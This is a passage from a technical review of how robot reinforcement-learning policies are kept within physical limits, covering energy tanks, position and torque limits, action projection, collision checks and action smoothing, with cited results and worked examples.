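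The same group added energy limits in *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* (Zhang, Solak and colleagues, 2025). During training, an attempt ended if the contact force exceeded 40 N or the policy broke an energy or power limit. The table gives results for policies tested under the limits they trained with, in 100 attempts for each of three runs.

| Limits in training | Success | Attempts that broke the force limit | Attempts that broke an energy or power limit |
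|---|---|---|---|
| Force only | 100% | 0 | not counted |
| Force, 8 J | 99.3% | 2 | 0 |
| Force, 4 J | 91.3% | 0 | 26 |
| Force, 8 J and 0.7 W | 62% | 0 | 7 |

The power limit hurt performance the most. Success rates under it varied widely between runs (standard deviation of 40 percentage points), and most failed attempts broke no limit, so the policies presumably ran out of time. The researchers explain that the power limit discouraged quick stiffness changes, which made the policies too conservative to explore the maze.

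They then tested the policies in simulation under a common budget of 6 J and 0.5 W, with and without a filter that enforced it. Without the filter, the policy trained on force alone consistently broke the power limit and did worst. It failed because it exceeded a limit it had never encountered in training, which does not mean the arm became unstable. The same policy had completed every attempt when there was no energy budget. With the filter, it completed the maze every time, as did the policy trained with a 4 J budget.

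The filter was therefore enough to keep these policies within their energy budget, and training with energy limits mainly reduced the energy they used. The policy trained on force alone drained its tank fastest, and the one trained with 4 J used the least energy. On a real Franka arm, each of the three policies trained with energy limits succeeded in all three trials, while the policy trained on force alone failed one of three by pressing too hard at a turn. The paper calls that failure non-passive in one place but says elsewhere that the filter kept the policy passive. Three trials per policy are too few to support firm conclusions.

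### Trading inertia for stiffness

Dinc, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Passivity-Guaranteed Variable Impedance and Compliance Control via Online Parameter Optimization*, do without a tank. Their controller can also change the hand's apparent mass, which is how heavy the arm feels to someone pushing it. Lowering this mass while the hand moves reduces the kinetic energy in the controller's energy balance and makes room for a stiffer spring. A thousand times a second, the software solves a small optimisation problem. It finds the rates of change in stiffness and apparent mass closest to the requested ones that satisfy

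½ṁv² + ½k̇x̃² − dv² ≤ 0

Here ṁ is the rate of change of the apparent mass, and v is the hand's velocity relative to its setpoint. On a seven-jointed Kinova arm, the controller followed a stiffness profile that jumped almost instantly between 400 and 600 N/m while satisfying the inequality. An energy tank given the same profile ran low after about 15 seconds and could no longer follow it. In simulation, the profile also violated Kronander and Billard's condition whenever the mass exceeded 1.5 kg.

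The inequality implies that the method will work poorly when the hand is slow and far from its setpoint. A hand pressed motionless against a surface has no kinetic energy and no damping loss, so a stretched spring cannot stiffen at all. Even at 0.2 m/s, cutting a 5 kg apparent mass to one tenth, the method's minimum, frees only 0.09 J, far short of the 1 J in the earlier example. Stiffening takes much less energy when the hand is close to its setpoint, as it often is in free motion.

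The method also needs a measurement of the external force. Dinc and colleagues tested it with programmed stiffness profiles, not a learned policy. Because they define passivity using the velocity relative to the setpoint, their proof does not cover energy that a policy adds by moving the setpoint.

### Stable is not gentle

The passivity constraint alone does not prevent high-impact forces, although *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* (2025) states that the constraint prevents them. If a hand with kinetic energy E hits a surface of stiffness k_s, the peak force is about √(2Ek_s). On a surface of 50,000 N/m, one joule produces 316 N. Keeping the peak force below 5 N would require less than 0.25 millijoules, which is far too little for most tasks.

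Small energy budgets are better suited to limiting speed. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) uses a tank to cap the robot's kinetic energy, following the technical specification on robots that share space with people. For a 5 kg hand, a cap of 0.16 J corresponds to 0.25 m/s. An impact at that speed can still reach the 125 N calculated earlier for the same surface.

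An energy tank that drains as the robot does work does not limit steady pressing force. Power is force times velocity, and a hand pushing against a rigid wall has no velocity, so it can press with 100 N indefinitely without draining the tank.

A robot that varies its stiffness therefore still needs a separate limit on force. Reference clipping is a good candidate because it also reduces the energy that stiffening can add. With the setpoint 5 cm away, raising the stiffness from 200 to 1,000 N/m adds 1 J without clipping and 0.19 J with a 5 mm clip.

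## How are limits on position, speed, acceleration and torque enforced?

Limits on position, speed, acceleration and torque depend on each other, so software that clips each quantity separately can satisfy every limit on one step and leave the robot unable to do so on the next. For example, a robot hand moving toward a workspace boundary at 0.5 m/s, under a speed limit of 1 m/s, breaks no limit until it reaches the boundary. To stop there within one tick of a 1,000 Hz control loop, it would have to decelerate at 500 m/s². If the arm can brake at only 2.5 m/s², the hand crosses the boundary.

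### How much room does stopping take?

A robot hand moving at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a travels v²/(2a) before it stops. At 0.5 m/s and 2.5 m/s², that is 5 cm. If braking starts 0.1 seconds late, for instance because the policy issues commands only every 0.1 seconds and has just issued one, the hand travels another 5 cm first. A position limit enforced only when the hand reaches the edge of the allowed box can therefore let it overshoot by 10 cm.

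To stay inside, the hand must be able to stop within the distance d that remains:

vT + v²/(2a) ≤ d

Solving for v gives the highest speed allowed at that distance:

v_max = √(a²T² + 2ad) − aT

| Distance to the wall (cm) | Allowed speed, no delay (m/s) | Allowed speed, 0.1 s delay (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.09 |

These speeds are slightly too high for a real arm because the formula assumes that the brakes reach full strength instantly. With a jerk limit of 25 m/s³, the deceleration takes 0.1 seconds to build up, so a hand moving at 0.5 m/s needs 7.4 cm to stop instead of 5 cm, not counting any delay.

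### Actions that always leave a way to stop

Kiemel and Kröger (2021), in *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints*, built this reasoning into the meaning of an action. On every decision, their software works out the lowest and highest acceleration, a_min and a_max, that each joint can take on next and still meet all its position, speed, acceleration and jerk limits later. The network's output m, between −1 and 1, then picks a point in that range:

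a = a_min + ½(1 + m)(a_max − a_min)

Suppose the allowed acceleration range in the middle of a joint's travel is −6 to 6 rad/s². A policy output of 0.5 then commands 3 rad/s². Close to a position limit, the range might be −6 to −4 rad/s², and the same output commands −4.5 rad/s². Even the maximum output of 1 would make the joint brake, so a random policy stays within the position limit just as a trained one does.

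The software calculates the highest acceleration that each limit would permit and uses the smallest as a_max. For the position limit, this is the acceleration that lets the joint stop exactly at the limit if it then brakes as hard as its other limits allow. The braking plan can change only when the policy makes a decision, whereas Reflexxes, an existing motion library, assumes continuous control. Reflexxes stayed within the limits at 300 decisions per second, but exceeded both the position and speed limits at 10 per second.

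Kiemel and Kröger compared their method with two reward penalties on a simulated Kuka arm that had to keep all seven joints moving as fast as possible. A hard penalty set the reward to zero when a joint broke a position or speed limit. A soft penalty reduced the reward gradually once a joint passed half of either limit. They ran each trained policy 1,000 times. The best possible average speed was 0.92 on the scale used here.

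| Method | Decisions per second | Average speed | Runs that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapped accelerations | 240 | 0.91 | 0% |
| Soft penalty | 240 | 0.51 | 8.0% |
| Hard penalty | 240 | 0.71 | 52.7% |
| Mapped accelerations | 20 | 0.88 | 0% |
| Soft penalty | 20 | 0.44 | 1.2% |
| Hard penalty | 20 | 0.58 | 41.5% |

The speed comparison favours the mapping because the task rewards working close to the limits, which the soft penalty discourages. A better-tuned penalty might narrow the gap. The violations matter more than the difference in speed. Fully trained policies still broke the limits under either penalty, and one joint reached 1.69 times its permitted speed.

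The guarantee applies to the commanded motion. The joint follows this motion through a tracking controller that lags slightly, so the real motion needs some margin. A policy that balances a ball on a plate was also transferred from simulation to a real arm, where it made 20 decisions per second, but no success rate is reported.

### Testing the brakes before moving

Limits on joint position, speed and acceleration are easier to enforce because the software can handle each joint separately. Whether two arms collide, or how much torque a shoulder needs, depends on all the joints together. *Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors* (Kiemel and Kröger, 2022) handles this by simulating each movement before the robot makes it.

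Every 0.1 seconds, the software takes the motion the policy proposes, adds a braking movement that brings the whole robot to rest, and runs both in a physics simulator. If nothing comes within 1 cm of anything else and no joint exceeds its torque limit, the robot carries out the proposed motion. Otherwise, it carries out the braking movement that passed the test on the previous step, so it always has a tested way to stop.

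They tested this on a simulated two-armed humanoid that had to touch as many target points as possible in eight seconds.

| Training and testing | Targets reached | Runs with a collision | Steps on which braking replaced the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision check | 18.57 | 64.8% | – |
| Check added after training | 14.86 | 0% | 23.0% |
| Check used throughout | 16.08 | 0% | 9.1% |

Adding the check after training reduced the number of targets reached by about a fifth, compared with about an eighth when the policy trained with it. Basing the reward on commanded rather than measured motion recovered more of the loss, raising the score to 17.60.

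With a simulated industrial arm's torque limits lowered by 40%, a policy with only the collision check broke a torque limit in 52.3% of runs. Adding the torque check removed these violations but reduced the score from 8.90 to 8.20 targets. When two arms shared a workspace, the score dropped more, from 8.43 to 6.18.

In the hardest case, a simulated robot with four arms, the smallest gap was 0.19 cm, although the software was supposed to keep 1 cm. The software checked distances only 100 times a second and used commanded positions instead of actual ones. The full check was fast enough for a single arm, but on the four-arm robot it took up to 12.9 seconds for eight seconds of movement, which is too slow for real use. In a test on a real Kuka arm, a monitor was turned to block the target and the model was updated to match. The arm stopped in front of the monitor.

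The method requires the location of every obstacle, and the obstacles must stay still because a moving one can hit a robot at rest. Kiemel (2024), in *Online Generation of Safely Executable Robot Trajectories Using Reinforcement Learning*, later trained a backup policy to dodge moving obstacles and a second network to estimate when the robot should switch to that policy. This reduced collisions but could not rule them out.

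*Learning the Right Abstraction* (2026) uses a simpler check. The software samples five arm poses along the path from the current setpoint to the proposed one. If the arm would touch the ground, the vehicle carrying it, or itself in any of these poses, the setpoint stays unchanged and the policy loses reward. Holding the setpoint works when the arm moves slowly, but at high speed the arm would need room to stop, which this check does not reserve.

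### Correcting an unsafe action

Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017), in *OptLayer*, used action projection. Their software finds the nearest safe action by solving a small optimisation problem on every step:

minimise ½‖x − ã‖² subject to Gx ≤ h

Here ã is the proposed change in joint angles, x is the change the robot will make, and G and h define the limits. The UR5, a six-jointed industrial arm, had 36 limits on joint position, speed and torque, and 20 on collisions.

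The collision limits slow the arm as it approaches something. Once the distance d falls below an outer threshold d_M, the approach speed may be at most

ξ (d − d_m) / (d_M − d_m)

where d_m is the minimum distance and ξ is a constant. With ξ at 0.5 m/s and thresholds of 10 and 2 cm, the arm may approach at 0.25 m/s when it is 6 cm away. This rule is safe only if the arm can brake hard enough to follow it. An arm that enters the zone at 0.5 m/s would have to decelerate at ξ²/(d_M − d_m), or 3.1 m/s², which is more than the 2.5 m/s² in the earlier example.

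In simulation, a policy trained without the correction learned to reach its target but not to avoid the obstacle. With the correction, the arm had no collisions in 7,000 attempts, whichever of three methods updated the policy. The real arm knocked over a balloon when it ran the uncorrected policy. With the correction, it learned from scratch for six hours next to a cake without touching the cake.

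These are good results for slow reaching movements, but the optimisation considers only the next step. Kiemel and Kröger point out that a fast arm can reach a state where no action satisfies every limit. If a joint must brake at 4 rad/s² to stay within its range but its motor can manage only 3 rad/s², the optimisation has no solution. *X-Safe* (2026) adds that moving actions to the edge of the safe set often destabilises learning.

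### Looking up the safe speed

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Jerk-Bounded Trajectory Generator* (Alizadeh Kolagar, Heydari Shahna and Mattila, 2024) also maps actions into a safe range, but does much of the calculation in advance. Before training, the software calculates the highest speed at which each joint can still stop before reaching its limit, for each distance from that limit, much as in the table of allowed speeds above. During training, it finds which speeds are both within this stored maximum and reachable by the next decision. The network's output then selects one of them.

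The policy acts 20 times a second, and between decisions a trajectory generator produces a smooth curve that stays within the acceleration and jerk limits. The test used a heavy crane-like machine because abrupt commands easily make such machines vibrate. The evidence comes only from simulation and consists of graphs of individual movements, with no count of limit violations. The stored speeds also account only for fixed joint limits, so avoiding self-collisions and obstacles would require another method.

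### Reshaping the action space near a wall

ATACOM, short for "acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold", changes what actions mean as the robot nears a limit. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, write each limit as k(s) ≤ 0, where s is the robot's state, and add a variable μ for the room that is left:

k(s) + μ = 0

The states that satisfy this equation form a surface called the constraint manifold. The policy can command only motion along this surface. One extra term cancels drift, and another pulls the robot back to the surface if it leaves it.

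For a single wall at distance μ, the result is easy to write down. If u is the policy's action, the hand's speed is

v = u · α(μ) / √(1 + α(μ)²)

where α is a function that falls to zero at the wall. With α = 10μ and μ in metres, the hand moves at 71% of the commanded speed when it is 10 cm from the wall and at 10% when it is 1 cm away. Motion parallel to the wall keeps its full speed. In this simple case, the hand also retreats from the wall slowly, because the same factor applies in both directions. Liu and colleagues found that if α shrinks the actions too much, the robot becomes so cautious that it does not reach its target in time. A steeper α costs less speed but needs a faster control loop.

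A Kuka arm trained with the method learned to play air hockey under 21 limits, including separate minimum heights for the hand, wrist and elbow. In simulation, the arm violated at least one limit in 0.1% of training attempts, mainly because the policy ran at only 50 Hz and the arm did not follow its commands exactly. The policy then scored in 87% of simulated attempts but only 12% of attempts on the real table. After 3,000 more attempts on the real arm over about 24 hours, it scored in 71%, and the largest violation during testing stayed close to zero.

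One of their simulations shows that enforcing one limit can cause violations of another. When they set ATACOM's estimate of the arm's maximum speed too high, it commanded speeds that the arm could not reach. The tracking controller clipped those speeds, so the arm no longer moved along the safe surface and violations rose. Underestimating the maximum speed generally reduced violations but made the shots slower. The researchers call designing constraints that account for the motors' limits an open problem.

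ATACOM also protects only one step at a time. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), by the same researchers, gives the example of prey that avoids each predator but ends up trapped by the group.

For a slow arm with fixed limits, projection or a stored speed table is probably enough. For a fast arm, the strongest argument is for the tested braking movement, because it establishes before the arm moves that the arm can stop. ATACOM has the longest record of learning on real hardware, but it depends on well-designed constraints.

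### Drawing the workspace box

Most laboratories use a much simpler limit, a box that the robot's hand must stay inside. One way to choose the box's size is to steer the arm through the task and record how far it goes. *Find joint limits* documents a command for this in LeRobot, an open-source robot-learning library. In an example from a guide to LeRobot, the box measures about 7.5 by 28 by 7 cm. Because the command stores the extremes, one careless movement by the operator enlarges the box.

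Position limits also depend on their reference point. *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets position bounds relative to the hand's pose at the start of the attempt. With bounds like these, if the arm starts 3 cm too low, the lower height limit is also 3 cm too low.

A fixed margin inside the wall helps only at low speed. In real_robot's *envs*, the control software for the xArm, another research arm, has a default boundary-clipping setting of 10 mm. By the earlier formula, the example arm could stop within 10 mm only if it were moving at about 0.09 m/s or less.

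A small box also speeds up learning, according to *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning* (2026). But a policy trained in the area in front of the robot reached its target only 64.5% of the time in the full workspace.

### What the box leaves out

Confining the hand to a box does not restrict the rest of the arm, so the elbow can still swing into a shelf. Safety planes on industrial robots have a similar gap. Universal Robots' *Safety Planes* warns that the planes restrict only the elbow and user-defined spheres around the tool, so other parts of the arm may cross them.

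Held tools are easy to overlook because they change during the task. If the hand tilts a level 20 cm screwdriver down by 30 degrees, the tip drops 10 cm even though the hand's position has not changed. Limiting the hand's orientation helps, as does moving the reference point to the tip of the tool. Cables are harder to account for because they bend and snag in ways that a fixed shape cannot describe.

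*Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) covers more of the arm by placing spheres over its critical parts and using ATACOM to keep each sphere away from obstacles. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) replaces simple shapes with a learned function that gives the distance to a complicated surface. Both methods can protect only what the model includes, so an unmodelled cable remains at risk.

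### When the hand rests against a wall

A policy often commands the robot's hand to move outside its allowed box, for instance when the target object lies just beyond the boundary. If the software clips each axis separately, it removes only the outward part of the command, and the hand slides along the boundary. If the software rejects the whole action, the hand stops until the policy outputs an allowed one.

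If delta actions accumulate in a stored setpoint and the software clips only the copy it sends to the controller, the edge of a box limit can cause windup, just as a physical wall does. Clipping the stored setpoint itself avoids this.

The box limits only the setpoint, and the hand's actual position can differ from it. If the floor of the box lies 5 mm below a tabletop and the policy keeps the setpoint on that floor, the hand presses on the table with 5 N at a stiffness of 1,000 N/m for as long as the setpoint stays there. A person can also push a compliant hand out of the box while the setpoint remains inside.

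The strictest response to a limit violation is to end the attempt. In *ENPIRE* (2026), leaving the safe region counts as a failure and triggers an automatic reset. This discourages the policy from approaching the boundary, but the arm still needs room to stop beyond it.

### Clipping torque

Torque clipping limits the torque each motor can be commanded to produce. *Joint Safety Limits Explained*, from the documentation of the PR2 research robot, gives an example in which the software reduces any command above 30 newton-metres to 30. This protects the gears and limits how hard the arm can push when it is not moving. But a motor also needs torque to hold the arm up and to brake it, and a plain clip limits that torque too.

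Suppose a joint carries 5 kg at a distance of half a metre, and the load is moving down at 0.5 m/s. Just holding the load takes 24.5 newton-metres, so only the torque above that can slow it:

| Torque limit (N·m) | Left for braking (N·m) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.5 | stops in 5.7 cm |
| 25 | 0.5 | stops in about 66 cm |
| 20 | none | the load speeds up as it falls |

Lowering the limit from 30 to 25 makes the stopping distance more than ten times as long, even though a lower limit looks safer. The same happens if the limit stays at 30 and the hand picks up another kilogram.

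Engineers can avoid this by clipping only the policy's share of the torque and then adding the torque that cancels gravity, as the Franka arm does. They can also set a tighter limit on torque that speeds a joint up than on torque that slows it down. The PR2 enforces its speed limit this way. Near the limit, its software reduces the torque allowed to speed the joint up, and above the limit it applies a damping torque.

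Neither method guarantees that the remaining torque is enough to stop in time. Kiemel and Kröger's simulated braking does check this, because it includes gravity and the motion of all the joints. The check is reliable only if the simulator has the correct weight for whatever the robot is holding.

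## What does smoothing a policy's actions protect, and what does it cost?

Smoothing protects a robot's motors and transmission and often helps the robot hold a target, but a smoothing filter slows the robot's reactions. A hard limit on jerk removes the worst jumps in a command, but a policy can still shake the robot without exceeding the limit.

### Why learned policies jitter

During training, the software usually adds random noise to the policy's output so that the robot tries new actions:

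a_t = μ(s_t) + ε_t

Here s_t is the measured state, μ(s_t) is the action the current policy would take without noise, and ε_t is the noise. Most algorithms draw a new ε_t at every step, so it may push the hand left on one step and right on the next.

Engineers normally switch off exploration noise after training, but the jitter can remain. Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026) explain in *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* that some of the rapid signals happen to earn high rewards during training, so the policy learns to reproduce them.

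The network itself can also amplify small changes in its input. For small changes,

change in action ≈ J_π × (change in state + change in sensor noise)

where J_π is the policy's Jacobian, the matrix that relates changes in its inputs to changes in its actions. If moving the hand 1 cm changes the action by 0.5, then a position reading that flickers by 1 mm makes the action flicker by 0.05 even when the hand is still. *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* (2026) traces part of this sensitivity to the second network that many algorithms train to estimate how good each action is. The policy follows the slope of that estimate, so an uneven estimate produces an uneven policy.

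Jitter appears even without noise or complicated dynamics. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) trained policies to follow a goal along a line, where the ideal action equals the remaining gap. The policies instead learned to switch between large actions in opposite directions and kept oscillating around the goal. The researchers also found that policies are more prone to this when they act much faster than the machine can respond.

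### What jitter does to a robot

In *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020) tried to train a humanoid's flexible neck, driven by four tendons, using independent noise on every step. The jitter damaged the robot, and they had to stop early because the tendons were rubbing against their bearings and would have broken.

Jitter also heats motors. The heat in a motor's windings grows with the square of the current, and the current is roughly proportional to torque. A torque that alternates between 0 and 10 newton-metres averages 5, but it produces twice as much heat as a steady 5. Mysore and colleagues report that an earlier learned drone controller oscillated enough to overheat the motors or make the drone unflyable.

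Tracking also suffers without smoothing. In *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained policies in simulation to hold a Franka arm's hand near a target. An unsmoothed policy kept the hand within 10 cm of the target for a second in every simulated attempt, but on the real arm, where it oscillated more, it did so for only 8.3% of 36 targets. A policy trained with their smoothing method did so for 72.2%.

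None of these studies measured wear over time. Raffin and colleagues score smoothness by averaging the squared change between successive actions, and they call this score a proxy for wear. Mysore and colleagues say their method reduced heating and wear, but they measured electric current, not temperature or the condition of the motors. Jitter plausibly increases wear, since repeated reversals load gears and bearings, but a score computed from commands doesn't measure how much of the jitter reaches those parts.

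Nor does smooth motion ensure gentle contact, as Azimi and colleagues' pushing tests showed.

### Filtering the output

*Heavy Metal Acrobatics* (2026), which describes controllers that make skid-steer loaders rear up and balance, gives the formula for a simple low-pass filter:

u_t = β u_{t−1} + (1 − β) a_t

Here u_t is the filtered command, and β, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the previous command remains. The loaders could run without the filter but behaved better with it. For a cart that swings up and balances a pole, *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) calls a similar filter critical for protecting the laboratory's equipment.

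Engineers usually specify a filter by its cutoff frequency f_c. A first-order filter like the one above multiplies the amplitude of a vibration at frequency f by f_c / √(f² + f_c²), as given in *Empowering Multi-Robot Cooperation via Sequential World Models* (2025). With a 3 Hz cutoff, a 15 Hz vibration shrinks to a fifth of its amplitude, while a 1 Hz movement keeps 95%.

The price is delay. The filter's time constant is

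τ = 1 / (2π f_c) = 1 / (2π × 3) ≈ 0.053 s

If the policy moves its target at a steady 0.5 m/s, the filtered target trails it by 0.5 m/s × 0.053 s, or about 2.7 cm. A second-order filter with the same cutoff removes high frequencies more sharply but increases the total lag to about 75 milliseconds, or 3.8 cm at this speed. *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (2025) used a second-order 3 Hz filter for walking.

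The lag matters most when something unexpected happens. If someone pushes the robot and the policy immediately commands a correction, the filter passes only 63% of that correction within 53 milliseconds and 95% within 159 milliseconds. A body moving sideways at 0.5 m/s travels 8 cm in those 159 milliseconds. Xie and colleagues reject output filters partly because the filters weaken the response to such disturbances.

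Smoothing also slows withdrawal from contact. Suppose a hand with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m presses on a table with 20 N because its setpoint is 2 cm below the surface. The policy then moves its target up to the surface. With the 3 Hz filter, the hand still presses with 7.4 N after 53 ms and takes 159 ms to fall to 1 N.

Filtering velocity commands can make the force rise after the policy has commanded a stop. If the hand touches the table while its setpoint is moving down at 0.5 m/s and the policy commands a stop, the setpoint sinks another 2.7 cm as the filtered velocity fades, which adds about 27 N. Clipping the reference after the filter would limit this force, which is a good reason to use that order, as SERL does.

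### The filter's hidden memory

A filter also makes the learning problem partially observable. Reinforcement learning normally relies on the Markov assumption, which is that the current state and action are enough to predict what happens next. With a filter, the result also depends on the previous filtered command.

At 50 decisions per second, a 3 Hz filter has a β of about 0.69. When the policy outputs 0, the robot receives 0.69 if the previous filtered command was 1 and −0.69 if it was −1. If the policy cannot observe the previous command, the same action can push the robot in opposite directions from the same observation.

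The remedy is to give the policy the filter's memory as an input. For a first-order filter, this adds one number per action component. Mysore and colleagues found that adding filters to training without any history could prevent learning altogether. Adding a history of states worked on simple tasks but failed on their drone. They also added filters to a policy that had been trained without them, and one type of filter made the policy lose control completely.

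The drone result does not rule out filters, since other teams have trained successfully with them. In *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024), a two-legged robot learned to jump with a 4 Hz filter. It still learned without the filter, but less well and with jittery motion. *Learning Robust, Agile, Natural Legged Locomotion Skills in the Wild* (2023) used a much lighter filter, with a β of 0.2, which would give a time constant of about 12 milliseconds at 50 decisions per second.

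Filtering the command doesn't guarantee smooth motion, either. Raffin and colleagues stopped the run that was damaging the tendons, then trained the neck with a 2 Hz filter. The neck tracked its targets about as precisely as with their own method, described below, but its movements were almost twice as jittery.

### Penalising changes in the reward

An engineer can instead subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the action changes:

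r′_t = r_t − w ‖a_t − a_{t−1}‖²

The weight w sets how much smoothness counts. Because the change is squared, going from −1 to 1 in a single step adds a penalty of 4w, while taking 20 equal steps adds a total of 0.2w.

This adds no fixed delay, but the weight is as hard to choose as it is for other penalties. According to the study of the two-legged robot, too large a weight can teach the robot to stand still instead of jumping.

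### Making the policy less sensitive

A third approach adds a smoothness term to the training loss, the quantity that the learning algorithm minimises when it adjusts the network. The algorithm can then calculate directly how to make the network smoother. Mysore and colleagues' 2020 method, CAPS, set the pattern for later work:

L = L_RL + λ_T ‖π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})‖ + λ_S ‖π(s_t) − π(s̃_t)‖

L_RL is the ordinary loss and π(s) is the policy's action in state s. The first added term (temporal) penalises differences between actions in successive states. The second (spatial) penalises differences between the actions for the state and for s̃_t, a slightly altered copy of it, which reduces sensitivity to sensor noise. The constants λ_T and λ_S weight the two terms.

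On a real quadrotor, the best earlier learned controller drew 22.87 amps on average. Ten controllers trained with CAPS averaged 4.86 amps, a reported cut in power of almost 80%. They followed the pilot's commanded rotation rates less accurately, with an error of 9.28 degrees per second compared with 5.19 for the earlier controller. A conventional controller tracked best, with an error of 5.01, and drew 8.07 amps. CAPS may not account for all of the reduction in power, because the earlier controller was also trained with a different, more complicated reward.

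*Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026) proposes ASAP, a method that aims to smooth a policy's actions without losing performance. It trains the network to predict its next action from the previous state, then penalises the difference between that prediction and the actual action. Another term penalises the second difference, a_{t+1} − 2a_t + a_{t−1}. This is zero for a steady ramp such as 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 but 0.4 for the zigzag 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, so the policy can move quickly as long as it doesn't keep reversing.

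For a simulated Franka arm reaching for targets, ASAP cut the average error from 0.90 to 0.62 cm and the smoothness score by 31.3%. The score, which CAPS introduced, measures the high-frequency content of the actions, so lower is smoother. But when the arm had to lift a cube, results varied more between training runs. Kwak and Hwang think the smoothing restricted exploration too much in some runs. All their tests were in simulation.

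Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, repaired an earlier method that compares the policy's behaviour in a state with its behaviour at points close by, spaced according to how far the robot moves in one step. They found three faults:

- With many sensor inputs, nearly all the comparison points counted as far away and received little weight.
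- The measure of difference levelled off for very different actions, so training had little effect where it was most needed.
- Averaging over all the data hid the worst cases. The new version gives these more weight.

In ten trials on a real Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, the smoothed policy's final tracking error was not significantly different from the ordinary policy's, but its joint speeds, torques and estimated mechanical work were lower. In a harder demonstration with sudden sideways commands, the robot fell under the ordinary policy but stayed up under the smoothed one. So smoothing need not make a robot slower to recover, at least when the smoothing comes from the policy itself and adds no filter delay. In a simulated task that rewarded speed, though, stronger smoothing lowered performance.

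Xie and colleagues penalise the policy's Jacobian directly:

L = L_RL + w ‖J_π‖²

The penalty is the sum of the squared entries of J_π. Calculating it made each training iteration of an ordinary network about 1.5 times slower. They therefore also designed a network that outputs a matrix K_t and applies it to the measured state, so that J_π is simply K_t. The table shows the percentage of the action signal's energy above 10 Hz when a simulated humanoid imitated three recorded motions.

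| Method | Walking | Backflip | Table-tennis footwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 8.8 | 26.6 | 27.1 |
| Reward penalty, weight 0.01 | 9.2 | 11.8 | 13.6 |
| Reward penalty, weight 0.1 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Reward penalty, weight 1 | 1.5 | failed to learn | 0.5 |
| Jacobian penalty, ordinary network | 2.1 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Jacobian penalty, new network | 0.9 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

A well-chosen reward penalty produced smoother actions than the Jacobian penalty on two of the three motions. But a single weight for the Jacobian penalty worked for all three, whereas the reward penalty weight that suited walking prevented the robot from learning the backflip. The new network controlled a real Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, but it is designed only for imitating recorded motions.

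### Is the temporal term enough?

CATS, a method by Ahn and colleagues, drops the spatial term. If two slightly different states can lead to the same next state, the temporal term pulls the actions for both towards the action for that next state, and therefore towards each other. Ahn and colleagues proved that the average squared difference between such pairs of actions is at most twice the temporal penalty, which also uses a squared difference. The proof does not show that all similar states share a next state, so they tested sensitivity to sensor noise by experiment. In all but one setting, CATS was about as insensitive to noise as several methods with a spatial term.

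They also increase the penalty gradually:

L = L_RL + (k/K) λ L_T

L_T is the temporal penalty, k is the number of training steps so far and K is the total. Across five simulated tasks and two learning algorithms, CATS lowered the smoothness score by 63.2% on average. The gradual increase in the penalty helped most on a four-legged walker trained with one of the algorithms. The walker scored 4,251 with CATS, 3,656 without smoothing and 2,572 with the full penalty from the start.

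On the real Franka arm, CAPS moved the hand slightly more smoothly than CATS but held it within 10 cm of 50% of the targets, compared with 72.2% for CATS. In the cube-placing task, CAPS succeeded in six of ten trials and CATS in five.

The 2020 drone results give less support for dropping the spatial term. With the temporal term alone, the smoothness score in flight (lower is smoother) was almost seven times as high as with both terms. CATS might do better because its final penalty can be stronger, but Ahn and colleagues did not test it on a drone.

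### Smoother exploration

None of these loss terms removes the noise that the software adds during training, and CATS deliberately applies little smoothing at first. That is acceptable in simulation, but a robot learning on real hardware needs smoother noise.

Raffin and colleagues make the noise depend on the robot's state:

ε_t = θ z(s_t)

Here z(s_t) is the features that the policy network computes from the state, and θ is a random matrix redrawn every n steps. Between redraws, the same state produces the same noise, so the noise changes only as the robot moves. With this method, the tendon-driven neck trained for two hours without a filter. A four-legged robot learned to walk in about eight hours and a model car learned to drive in less than 30 minutes, both entirely on real hardware.

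Another option is coloured noise, in which each random value resembles the ones before it. Its power at frequency f follows

S(f) ∝ 1/f^c

where c is 0 for independent "white" noise, 1 for pink noise and 2 for red noise. A larger c means slower changes. The idea is not new: *Colored Noise in PPO* (2023) already recommended a c of 0.5 as the default for PPO, a widely used learning algorithm.

In *Fade to... Red?*, López and Cruz (2026) compared white, coloured and state-dependent noise in 6,000 simulated training runs with a robot arm and a robot hand. Red noise cut the jerk of the commands during training to 32% of its value with white noise, without lowering final success. State-dependent noise cut it to 44%, but the policies trained with it learned worst. That may be partly because López and Cruz redrew the noise parameters θ only once per attempt, whereas Raffin and colleagues got better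 results by redrawing them every eight steps.

Red noise looks promising for an arm that trains on real hardware, though López and Cruz calculated jerk from simulated commands and have yet to confirm the benefit on a robot. But when noise alone drove the simulated arm, the gripper's maximum distance from its starting point averaged 24.5 cm with white noise and 61.4 cm with red, so an arm exploring with red noise will reach the edges of its workspace more often.

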